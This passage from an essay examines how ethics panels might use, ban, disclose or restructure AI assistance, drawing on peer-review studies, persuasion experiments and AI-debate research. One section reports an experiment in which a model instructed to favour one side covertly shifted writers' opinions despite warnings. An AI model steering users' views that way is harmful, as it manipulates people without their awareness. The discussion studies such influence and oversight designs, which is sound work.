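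The record also helps when nobody changes their mind. If a member and her AI assistant both approve the policy, nobody can normally tell whether she relied on the assistant. A judgment she signed before consulting it shows that her approval did not come from that conversation.

ICLR tried something similar on a large scale in 2025. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that commented on reviews after people had written them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews in which 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their review. So the procedure is practical, at least where reviewers already have to submit something in writing.

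### Five members who never ask

A reserved group offers more protection than a first judgment because its members have no AI advice to give way to. Suppose five of the dementia panel's eleven members never consult AI on the case, and each is right 60% of the time. If the AI's argument is mistaken, the chance that at least three of them will reject it is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

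The reserved group therefore catches the mistake 68% of the time, compared with 7.8% for a panel of eleven in which each member follows the assistant half the time.

The panel loses most of this benefit if it counts the five reserved members' votes together with the other six. If those six follow the assistant half the time, the full panel rejects the mistaken argument only 32% of the time. If they always follow it, they outvote the reserved members every time. The reserved members therefore need a separate vote with some consequence of its own.

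A veto would give the reserved group too much power. Five members who are each right 60% of the time will also reject a sound argument 32% of the time by majority vote. If the assistant is right in 70 cases out of 100, the group will disagree with it in about 20 of the 30 cases where the assistant is wrong and 22 of the 70 where it is right, so slightly more than half of the group's objections would be mistaken.

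Under a better rule, the group's disagreement would reopen the discussion, with both sides giving reasons. If this took too much time, the panel could reopen a case only when at least four of the five disagreed. That would cut false alarms to 9% of sound arguments, but the group would catch only 34% of mistaken ones.

Experiments give some support to the idea that people avoid more of an AI's mistakes if they never see its answer. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and online volunteers made decisions about tutoring, some of them with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its suggestion made more mistakes than those who hadn't. Tutors who saw only the AI's wrong verdict were wrong 66% of the time, and volunteers 75.5%.

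Unassisted readers may also notice things that no model mentions. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes research by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different developers review 1,404 conference papers. Even together, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. When models read one another's reviews, their ratings became more alike but no closer to the human ratings.

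Wei and colleagues also gave nine AI systems a set of reviews and asked them to accept or reject each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when the reviews came from AI, and on 5.8% when they came from people. That comparison is biased towards human reviews, because the conferences had those reviews when they made their decisions. The list of missed weaknesses is better evidence for a reserved group, even though the study gave the models no credit for valid problems that only they found.

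The 68% figure holds only if the reserved members judge separately and before hearing from their colleagues. If a member who has consulted an assistant speaks first, the reserved members may still hear the assistant's points through her. The submission itself can also mislead them. If it is persuasive enough to lower each member's accuracy to 45%, the group will catch the mistake only 41% of the time, and adding members will lower that rate further.

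### What a panel gives up

The simplest drawback of deliberating without AI is that it takes more time. Among ICML reviewers who used a model, 76.3% said it saved them time, and overwork was a common excuse for breaking the rules. A committee that bans AI without reducing its caseload will probably see either slower decisions or more secret use. Making members read the protocol in the room would stop them from using AI to prepare, which a closed session alone doesn't do. But if the protocol takes two hours to read, eleven members would spend a combined 22 hours reading before the discussion began.

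A ban also prevents AI from pointing out what people have missed. In an experiment that *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites, organisers planted a flaw in a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews mentioned it. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews of articles better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. The AAAI-26 conference added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Biswas (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, reports that the conference's system could detect a variety of scientific weaknesses much better than a simple AI reviewer.

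Comparisons of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated the AI-written reviews higher on five of seven criteria without knowing which reviews were AI-written.

People and models may pick up on different things. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that model reviews more often mentioned missing comparisons with other methods, while human reviews more often mentioned the cost of computing. An ethics panel working without AI might likewise remember that a patient was frightened but miss a contradiction between two pages far apart in a document.

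Members would get no such corrections under a full ban. With a judgment-first procedure, they can still get them later, and with a reserved group, the other six members can get them at any time. This is the main reason to prefer either option to a full ban, and the case for them gets stronger as AI systems improve.

Members also differ in how much they need help. A neurologist can read the dementia protocol unaided, but a lay member may not know many of the terms. If she cannot ask an assistant, she will probably ask the neurologist, and so will the other lay members. The ban would then replace a shared AI adviser with a shared human one, who may have stronger views about whether the research should go ahead. Some members also need help with writing. In ICML's surveys, about 40% of respondents said losing this help would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing. A committee could reduce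 both problems by giving everyone a glossary and letting members record their reasons aloud.

No rule for a single case can remove what members already learned from AI. A member who discussed advance consent with an assistant last spring may remember its arguments as her own, and could use them in a closed session without breaking any rule. The same applies to members of a reserved group. A committee could partly allow for this by including people in that group such as a former dementia nurse, whose objections come from caring for patients.

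## Would disclosing AI use help?

A committee cannot watch its members at home, so it could instead let them use AI and ask them to disclose it. In a disclosure, a reviewer or proposer states whether and how they used AI. This takes little effort, and members can still get whatever help AI gives them.

Disclosure could help in four ways. If the research group discloses that AI wrote the dementia submission, panel members may read it more warily. If members disclose their use of AI, colleagues can give less weight to an argument that several members got from the same assistant. A published statement of AI use would let patients and their families judge how the panel reached its decision. And if many committees collected disclosures in the same form, researchers could study AI's effect on moral review directly instead of inferring it from other fields.

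### Why "AI used" reveals too little

Suppose six of the panel's eleven members tick a box to say that they used AI. They might all have used it for something harmless, such as correcting spelling or looking up the legal meaning of "capacity". Or they might all have asked the same assistant whether the submission's reasoning was sound, and got the same three reasons to approve it. The chair would see six ticks either way. The table shows what she could learn in the second case if members disclosed more.

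| What members disclose | What the chair learns | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | Six members used AI | Whether it was the same AI |
| Model and version | All six used the same assistant | Whether it influenced their first judgment |
| Stage of use | All six consulted it before forming a view | What they wanted from it |
| Questions asked | All six asked whether the reasoning was sound | What it replied |
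| Full record, with replies | All six got the same three reasons, and no reply mentioned the patient who resists | Which reasons members would have thought of anyway |

Even with full records, someone will notice the shared source only by reading them side by side, because each reply looks like sensible advice on its own.

Some scientific conferences ask for more than a ticked box. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, lets reviewers indicate the nature and extent of their AI use, which the programme committee sees when it discusses the review. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists dozens of tasks for authors. It requires disclosure for some, such as proposing hypotheses or interpreting results, but only recommends it for others, such as brainstorming and summarising literature. An ethics committee would need to require disclosure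 for both brainstorming and summarising, since a summary is most likely to leave out the resisting patient.

If a disclosure form doesn't specify how much detail to give, people may give very little. Researchers who took part in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) saw disclosure as an honour system. Some worried about how readers would react, and one planned to "keep it high level".

### Do warnings protect people?

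The most discouraging evidence on whether disclosure helps comes from an experiment on biased writing assistants, which Teng and colleagues cite. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays on disputed issues. While some of them typed, a model that the researchers had instructed to favour one side suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing a key.

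In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. On a five-point scale, those who had the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone don't explain the assistant's effect.

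The second experiment tested warnings. Its 1,097 participants gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some of them about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them, much as participants in the trolley experiments underestimated the effect of ChatGPT's advice.

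The researchers measured only short-term effects. Still, the later message failed, so a panel member who learns at the meeting that her summary was slanted may keep the opinion it gave her.

Warnings worked better in two other studies. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 talked with 2,144 Americans and tried to correct an economic misconception each of them held. The strongest warning was that the model's training data favoured the opposing political party, and included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. It reduced the change in people's beliefs by 28%, and people who saw it argued back more. A milder version reduced the change by 23%, and both warnings had a larger effect than a notice about bias in general.

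Most of the model's influence remained even after a warning designed to provoke distrust. The warning also reduced the influence of advice that most economists would call correct. Similarly, a member who discounts everything an assistant tells her will discount its good objections along with its bad reasons.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from the colour of cells in a picture. A simulated AI always gave the wrong answer for one type of sample. In one experiment, people who had read a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes misclassified about 17% of those samples, compared with about 30% for people who had not. When both groups then worked without the AI, the warned group still made about half as many of these errors as the other group. But in a further experiment,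 people with AI support made more errors than people without it, even if they had been warned.

A general notice that a text comes from AI may do nothing. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a basic AI label had no measurable effect on how people saw the system. Labels that explained its tendency to flatter made people trust it slightly less, but had limited effect on whether its advice swayed them.

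One plausible explanation for these mixed results is that a warning helps people who can act on it. In the diagnosis task, anyone who doubted the AI could look at the picture and see which colour was more common. In the political experiment, people had a reason to argue. But an essay writer who knows that her assistant is biased towards the death penalty still has to work out which of her thoughts came from the assistant. A warning on the dementia submission would therefore be more useful if it named something to check, such as whether the protocol explains what staff will do when a patient pulls away.

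### How ICLR's disclosure rule fared

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors, reviewers and area chairs to disclose any use of a language model, and it held reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews. In November 2025, authors began to complain about reviews that appeared to come straight from a chatbot, and one researcher offered a bounty to anyone who would measure the problem.

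Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, analyzed ICLR reviews with a model from Pangram, which sells software that detects AI writing. The model sorts texts into five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. It put 15,899 reviews, or 21%, in the last category, and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. To check the model, Emi ran it on reviews from 2022, nearly all of which must have been written by humans, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated.

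That check suggests that the software rarely flags human-written reviews as AI-written, but it can't show how many AI-written reviews the software misses. Pangram also gains customers if the problem looks large. Some of these reviewers may have disclosed their AI use, so the estimate is not a count of rule-breakers. ICLR's retrospective does not report how many reviewers disclosed it.

ICLR responded by announcing that it would use detectors to find suspect reviews, but would punish a reviewer only if a senior colleague found concrete evidence of a problem, such as false claims or invented references. Penalties could include rejecting the reviewer's own papers. ICLR later explained that the organisers had run two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated a flag as one possible sign of low quality, as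 they would if a review were too short. The organisers did not want to penalise reviewers who had made reasonable judgments and used AI only for the writing.

This treated individuals fairly, but it meant that ICLR mostly enforced quality rather than disclosure. A competent review that repeats what three other reviewers got from the same model would pass. ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can compare them and find such repetition. Ethics committees keep their decisions private, so outsiders cannot make that comparison, and a disclosure rule would matter more there.

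The conference has since made its rule stricter. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who generates or edits part of a review with AI to also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. A large mismatch between the original and the final review counts as misrepresentation. This combines full disclosure with something like a judgment-first procedure, and lets the chairs see what changed. It still relies on reviewers to admit that they used AI, and Agarwal and colleagues caught 506 ICML reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to.

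### What researchers learn when they can identify AI use

Sharma and colleagues' study of AI-assisted reviews shows why disclosures are worth collecting. The researchers had none, so they estimated from each text's vocabulary how much of it a model had written, and counted the text as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%.

The dementia panel should fear that reviewers who use AI will favour arguments written with AI. Sharma and colleagues found no significant favouritism of this kind when they compared reviews of the same paper, among papers of similar quality. Their initial comparison had suggested it. Reviewers who used AI scored papers written without much AI 0.25 points higher than unassisted reviewers did, but scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. However, AI-assisted papers were more common among the weakest submissions (6.2%) than among the strongest (2.2%), and AI-assisted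 reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general.

When GPT-4o wrote reviews entirely by itself, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7 out of 10, whether the paper was good or bad. Reviewers who used AI still distinguished between good and bad papers. A record that only notes "AI used" would put a reviewer who polished her own criticisms with AI in the same category as one who pasted in a chatbot's verdict.

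Vocabulary is a crude guide to AI use, and this method relied on the word choices of older OpenAI models. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't see the original scores, because the conference website overwrites them when reviewers change their minds after discussion. Reviewers could solve both problems by disclosing at what stage they used AI and what their first judgment was. But if the reviewers who delegate most are also the ones who don't disclose it, AI will look less harmful in the disclosed cases than it is.

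### Why members might keep quiet

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, involving more than 5,000 people, which found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less, whether the disclosure is voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell by 18% among investors and 20% among a designer's clients, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell even more when someone else exposed a person's AI use than when the person disclosed it.

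Disclosing AI use is therefore the safer choice only if being found out is likely enough. Suppose disclosure would lower colleagues' trust in a committee member by 10 points, and being found out would lower it by 20. She would do better to stay silent unless the chance of being found out were above one half. That chance is probably close to zero for someone who consults a chatbot alone at home.

People may also benefit from not disclosing that they used AI. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), thousands of readers judged political paragraphs without knowing which writers had used AI. Writers seemed more competent and more opinionated when they had used it. Someone who discloses modest use may not be believed. Participants in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) gave up their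 own money to punish people who used AI, and they punished those who reported low use more harshly than those whose low use they could observe.

Later work on the trust penalty is divided. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* confirmed it in a new experiment and a replication, and traced it to doubts about whether the person's work was typical, committed and authentic. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* found a similar effect on ratings of creative writing in 16 experiments with 27,491 people. By contrast, participants in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* played two games for real money and mostly did not punish partners who disclosed AI use. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when they knew a model had been involved. Many of these experts favoured disclosure in principle, and without it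 they focused on looking for signs of AI writing.

This suggests that the penalty depends on what a group considers normal, so a committee might reduce it by making disclosure routine for everyone. That is a guess, though, because none of the studies above tested people who review moral questions, and *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the disclosure experiments it reviews all come from American, Dutch and British samples.

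The amount of detail may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, one line about AI use, or a detailed statement. Only the detailed statement lowered trust, although about two-thirds of the participants said they preferred it. Readers also checked an article's source more often when they saw one line, and more often still with the detailed statement. Extra checking is a problem for a newspaper that wants subscribers, but a review panel would welcome it, because a member would find the patient whom a summary left out by going back to the original protocol.

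Institutions have done little to protect people who disclose AI use. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and related bodies. Nine of the ten required authors to disclose AI use, but none explained how reviewers should interpret a disclosure. Only Wiley stated that AI use was not grounds for rejection. Li proposes four safeguards: a promise in the reviewers' own guidelines not to penalise disclosure, guidance on how to interpret it, separate treatment of different uses of AI, and a channel for complaints.

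### Who should see the full record?

Full records of AI use are the best evidence of a shared source, but publishing them would do harm. A member's questions might reveal details of unpublished research or identifiable patients, as well as half-formed thoughts. To test the dementia policy, a member may need to ask whether a frightened patient's resistance should count for anything, and she might not ask if her question could appear in a newspaper.

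Legislators could also object that disclosure would violate their legislative privilege. The Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution protects members of Congress from having to answer outside Congress for their legislative work, and many other parliaments have a similar privilege. A legislator could argue that the questions she asks an assistant about a bill are part of that work. The privilege exists to stop prosecutors and courts from intimidating her, and they could use a log of her doubts to do that. But the privilege mainly limits what outsiders can demand, so a chamber could still require disclosure under its own rules.

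Neither objection rules out disclosure to a restricted audience. ICLR shows reviewers' original assessments to senior chairs but not to authors. A committee could likewise give full records to its chair or to an auditor from outside the institution. It could then publish only how many members consulted AI, which products they used, at what stage, and whether they received the same reasons from AI. The public would have to trust whoever compared the records. Researchers could later study the records with names and patient details removed.

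A member who pastes a protocol into a chatbot has already shared confidential material with a company by the time they disclose the AI use. QIP lets reviewers give confidential material only to services that protect it and do not train their general models on it. A committee that provided such a service could keep the records itself instead of relying on members to save and submit them. Members could still use another chatbot in private, as they could under any of these rules.

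### What should colleagues do with a disclosure?

Suppose the dementia panel votes eight to three to approve the policy, and the records show that six of the eight got their reasons from one assistant. Two members agree on all the facts in the records but disagree about how to count the votes. One argues that every vote counts, so the policy passes. The other wants to count the six as a single vote, which would tie the panel at three to three.

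Both ways of counting the six votes are partly wrong. Counting them in full treats one source as six, but counting them as one assumes that none of the six voters checked the reasons or would have approved the policy without them. The panel should choose a rule for such cases before the vote, while nobody knows which side it will help.

That rule would have to go further than Li's safeguards, which tell reviewers to judge disclosed work on its merits. This is the right way to treat an argument anyone can check, but it would leave the six votes at full weight. The panel could discount the repetition without treating the six members who disclosed AI use as lazier or less honest than the five who disclosed nothing. It could examine the assistant's three reasons once, as one contribution, and ask all eleven members what those reasons leave out.

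## Can AI help a panel without supplying its verdict?

Bans and disclosure rules both address the risk that an AI assistant's opinion may replace the panel members' own. Some researchers would instead change the assistant's job. It could raise arguments the panel has missed, question members about their reasons, set out both sides of a dispute or comment on a finished draft, while leaving the conclusion to people. Members would keep much of the help they would lose under a ban. But even without giving a verdict, the assistant still influences the panel's decision through which points it mentions, how it words them and how much space it gives them.

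### Adding the arguments nobody has raised

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested a chatbot called ArgumentBot. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing by text whether health care should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with a prepared list of arguments, picked one that nobody had mentioned and posted a question about whether the group had considered it.

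In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups made 14.7 distinct arguments on average without the bot and 16.2 with it, a rise of about 10%. The second, with 2,611 people, also varied the bot's label. Groups made 15.4 arguments without the bot, 17.4 when it was labelled a moderator and 16.6 when it was labelled an AI moderator. The difference between the two labels was not statistically significant, so telling people that the moderator was an AI may not have reduced the number of arguments they made.

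The researchers left the bot's own messages out of these counts, but participants could still raise the total by repeating the bot's arguments. The bot offered three arguments per discussion and groups gained at most two, so the totals don't show that anyone thought of something new. Repetition can still be useful, since a panel has to hear an objection before discussing it. More seriously, the count covered only arguments on the list, so the results would not show whether the bot's interruption stopped someone from raising an objection the researchers had not foreseen.

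To build that list, the researchers surveyed 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society, and two of the team sorted the answers into arguments. The model was therefore supposed to introduce only what a person had already thought worth saying, which I think is the best feature of the design. But the list had no fringe opinions, and in the second experiment participants rated the discussion as less representative under most versions of the bot. Vuk and colleagues suggest that people with unusual views felt left out, but also suspect that the bot's remarks interrupted the conversation. A list for the dementia panel would need contributions from nurses and relatives, because one written only by researchers and ethicists might omit the patient who pulls away from the needle.

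The model still chose which missing argument to raise. It was told to pick at random, which language models do badly, as Parikh's one-word census showed. If the model favours a few arguments on the list, every panel that uses it will hear those few. Ordinary software could make the random choice instead. But if a committee skipped the list and asked a standard assistant which arguments the committee had missed, the model would control the whole selection.

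### Questioning members before they meet

An assistant can also ask a member about her view without giving its own. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in groups of three. Each participant read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

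Participants then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to an AI model that helped them examine what their view rested on, what they knew versus what they assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote about the same three questions without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy for ten minutes in groups whose members had all done the same activity.

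The researchers scored each message for qualities such as how well the participant justified their position, how they treated counterarguments and whether they looked for common ground. Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. Writing alone made no detectable difference.

The benefit appeared only in groups whose members had disagreed at the start. If all eleven members of a panel have read their shared adviser's summary and lean towards approval, they resemble the groups that gained nothing.

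The scores may favour the AI groups because the same model, Google's Gemma 4, questioned the participants and scored the discussions. People who had just talked to it may have picked up habits of argument that it scores highly. Li and colleagues checked its scoring against another Google model and against human ratings of 108 messages, and found good agreement. This makes a large bias unlikely, but the whole effect was fairly small, so even a small bias could matter. A panel can also argue politely and give careful reasons but still miss the most important objection.

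During the seven minutes, 30% of those who talked to the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. After the group discussion, however, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far, and in the same average direction. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer anyone. It is good evidence that the AI did not push people towards one side of these policies, but panel members can keep their separate conclusions while all thinking about the same few considerations.

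Opinions also converged most in the AI groups. On a seven-point scale, the gap between a group's most opposed members shrank during discussion by 0.56 points if they had first talked with the AI, 0.45 if they had written and 0.37 if they had watched the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI prepared people to reach a deeper consensus. It may have, but they could also have converged because one model had led them all through the same subjects.

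The model's instructions, which the researchers published, show how this could happen. They forbade it to take sides or praise the user's position, but allowed it to point out an assumption or introduce one competing consideration. In the last two minutes, it had to turn the conversation towards a summary of the user's view, so she might enter the discussion with the model's wording of her position in mind.

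Suppose the model asks each member of the dementia panel what she assumes about the patient's capacity at the time of signing. All eleven will think harder about capacity, and perhaps none of them about the needle. The model will have chosen the subject, even though each member answers for herself. The experiment also can't show whether people benefited from the questioning or from the considerations the model supplied, since those who wrote alone got neither follow-up questions nor new points.

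A committee is unlikely to get these results from a standard product. Li and colleagues built their system to be neutral, but companies design their assistants to answer questions, so a member who asks one to interview her may soon be getting advice. The researchers also warn that even a carefully neutral system could steer opinion without anyone intending it, and call for open instructions and further audits.

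### Letting two assistants argue

When a single assistant presents both sides, it determines how strong each case is. In a debate, two AI systems instead argue for opposite answers, and a person judges between them. Researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

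In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on questions about science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, for example about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. They then read a three-round debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides, and chose again.

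Ninety-two people answered a question, read a debate about it, and answered again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance, but their confidence rose by 16 points out of 100, compared with 10 for the debate readers.

The adviser did poorly partly because the researchers had it argue for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. An ordinary assistant would argue for the truth more often, but the comparison is still useful for understanding what happens when an adviser is wrong. About a fifth of participants in each condition switched from a wrong answer to the right one, so debate helped mainly by protecting people who were already right. Of those who read a debate, 4.3% gave up a right answer, compared with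 22.5% of those with a single adviser.

Their final accuracy was 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 people, the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that they improved is stronger, since 19 people moved to the right answer and four moved away from it.

Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy. In a separate condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Group members were not experts and had read the same debate, so they probably had little new to tell one another, unlike a panel that includes a dementia nurse.

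Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges and instructed some of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed several models and gave the judges different personal backgrounds. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that may be due to chance. In these single-model panels, judges in the minority changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong, while the opposite happened in mixed panels. The experiment can't show whether the different models or the different backgrounds helped.

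All these questions had documented answers. Carro and colleagues left out questions of value because a change of mind about them would not show that anyone's judgment had improved. Moral disputes also differ in a way that affects debate. A debater can expose a mistake only if it detects it, and has an incentive to expose it only if doing so helps its side.

Suppose two copies of one model debate the dementia policy. Both might treat a valid signature as settling the matter, and spend three rounds on whether the patient understood what she signed. The fact that she now pulls away from the needle would help the case against the policy, but the copy arguing that side may miss it if the other copy does. Models from two developers might do somewhat better, although they often overlook the same things.

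Debaters may also leave out considerations that help neither side. If one must argue for approval and the other for rejection, neither gains by proposing a study that only observes patients. Whoever words the two positions has therefore excluded some of the panel's options. Carro and colleagues gave both debaters the same number of words, which is fair to the debaters but can make a weak case look as substantial as a strong one. They had both sides write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges may favour whoever speaks second.

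I expect debate to help a moral panel most with the factual claims in a submission, such as whether anyone can study late dementia without these participants. One side can be plainly wrong about such a claim, and the other side has a reason to say so.

### Commenting on a finished draft

For its 2025 conference, ICLR used a tool that gave reviewers feedback only after they had submitted their judgments. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five language models that read each selected review together with the paper and looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers received the suggestions privately about an hour after submission and could ignore them.

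The researchers randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for this treatment, and 18,946 of them received comments. Reviewers revised 26.6% of those, compared with 9.4% in the control group. When two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, they preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample contained only reviews whose authors had adopted most of the suggestions, so the 89% figure shows the tool at its best.

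The tool seems to have had little effect on verdicts. It never saw the reviewers' scores, and average score changes did not differ significantly between the groups. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zou and Thakkar say in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that this fits the tool's purpose of improving the discussion between authors and reviewers without arguing for or against a paper.

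Thakkar and colleagues also designed the tool not to suggest new ideas, but their examples show how hard that is. One reviewer complained that a paper covered only image classification. The tool suggested asking how the method might be adapted to other visual tasks and what challenges would arise. The reviewer added both questions word for word, and the paper's authors would have read them as the reviewer's own.

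Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 reviewers about the feedback and interviewed nine. The survey probably attracted people who liked the tool, since 56.9% said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial. One reviewer reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Others ignored the suggestions because they thought their comments were already clear, or because the tool only addressed their wording.

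Respondents were neutral on average about whether the AI made them feel less ownership of their reviews, and Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a loss. But answers varied widely, so some respondents must have felt less ownership. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. If ethics committees are similar, the tool would most influence new and lay members, whose views differ most from the experts'.

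A comment can also change what a reviewer asks for. The ICLR tool prompted reviewers to be specific and "actionable", which suits a scientific paper that its authors can improve. Suppose a member of the dementia panel writes that holding a frightened patient to an old signature seems wrong. A similar tool might suggest that she ask the researchers how they will monitor distress. That request would be clearer and easier to satisfy, but it would turn her objection to the whole policy into a condition for approving it. The tool would also expand only on points she had already made, without raising any she had missed.

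Thakkar and colleagues may already have the data to check whether feedback makes reviewers more alike. They randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for comments. If the tool pushes reviewers towards the same points, reviews of the same paper should overlap more in the group where all were eligible than in the group where none were. Gusev's method of counting shared criticisms would measure that overlap.

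### How to test these designs on moral cases

None of these experiments involved a panel reviewing a moral proposal, although Medicaid work requirements raise some of the same issues. The trial suggested earlier, in which committee members review old protocols with a known ethical problem, could test all four designs. Some panels would get help from AI, some would get the same help from a person or a printed sheet, and some would get none. The second group matters because the benefit may come from the task rather than the AI. If a printed list of objections works as well as ArgumentBot, a committee can use the list instead.

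To count mistakes, the researchers could wait until members have voted, then show them the objection they missed and ask whether it would have changed their minds. People with experience of such studies should supply the objection, because a model might have the same blind spots as the tool.

Each design also needs a measure of its own.

| AI's role | What to measure | Result that should worry a committee |
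|---|---|---|
| Adding arguments | Objections from members that are not on the list | Members raise fewer than they do without the bot |
| Questioning members | The objections each member brings to the meeting | Members bring the same ones more often than after talking to different colleagues |
| Arguing both sides | Whether members notice an objection that both sides omit | They notice it less often than members who read only the protocol |
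| Commenting on drafts | Whether a member's objection keeps its force after revision | Reasons to refuse become requests for small changes |

A tool could help the average panel find one more objection and still lead panels at twenty hospitals to overlook the same one. If a test reported only the average, that tool would look successful. To detect the shared omission, researchers would need to give many panels the same protocol, with and without the tool, and count how many miss each objection.
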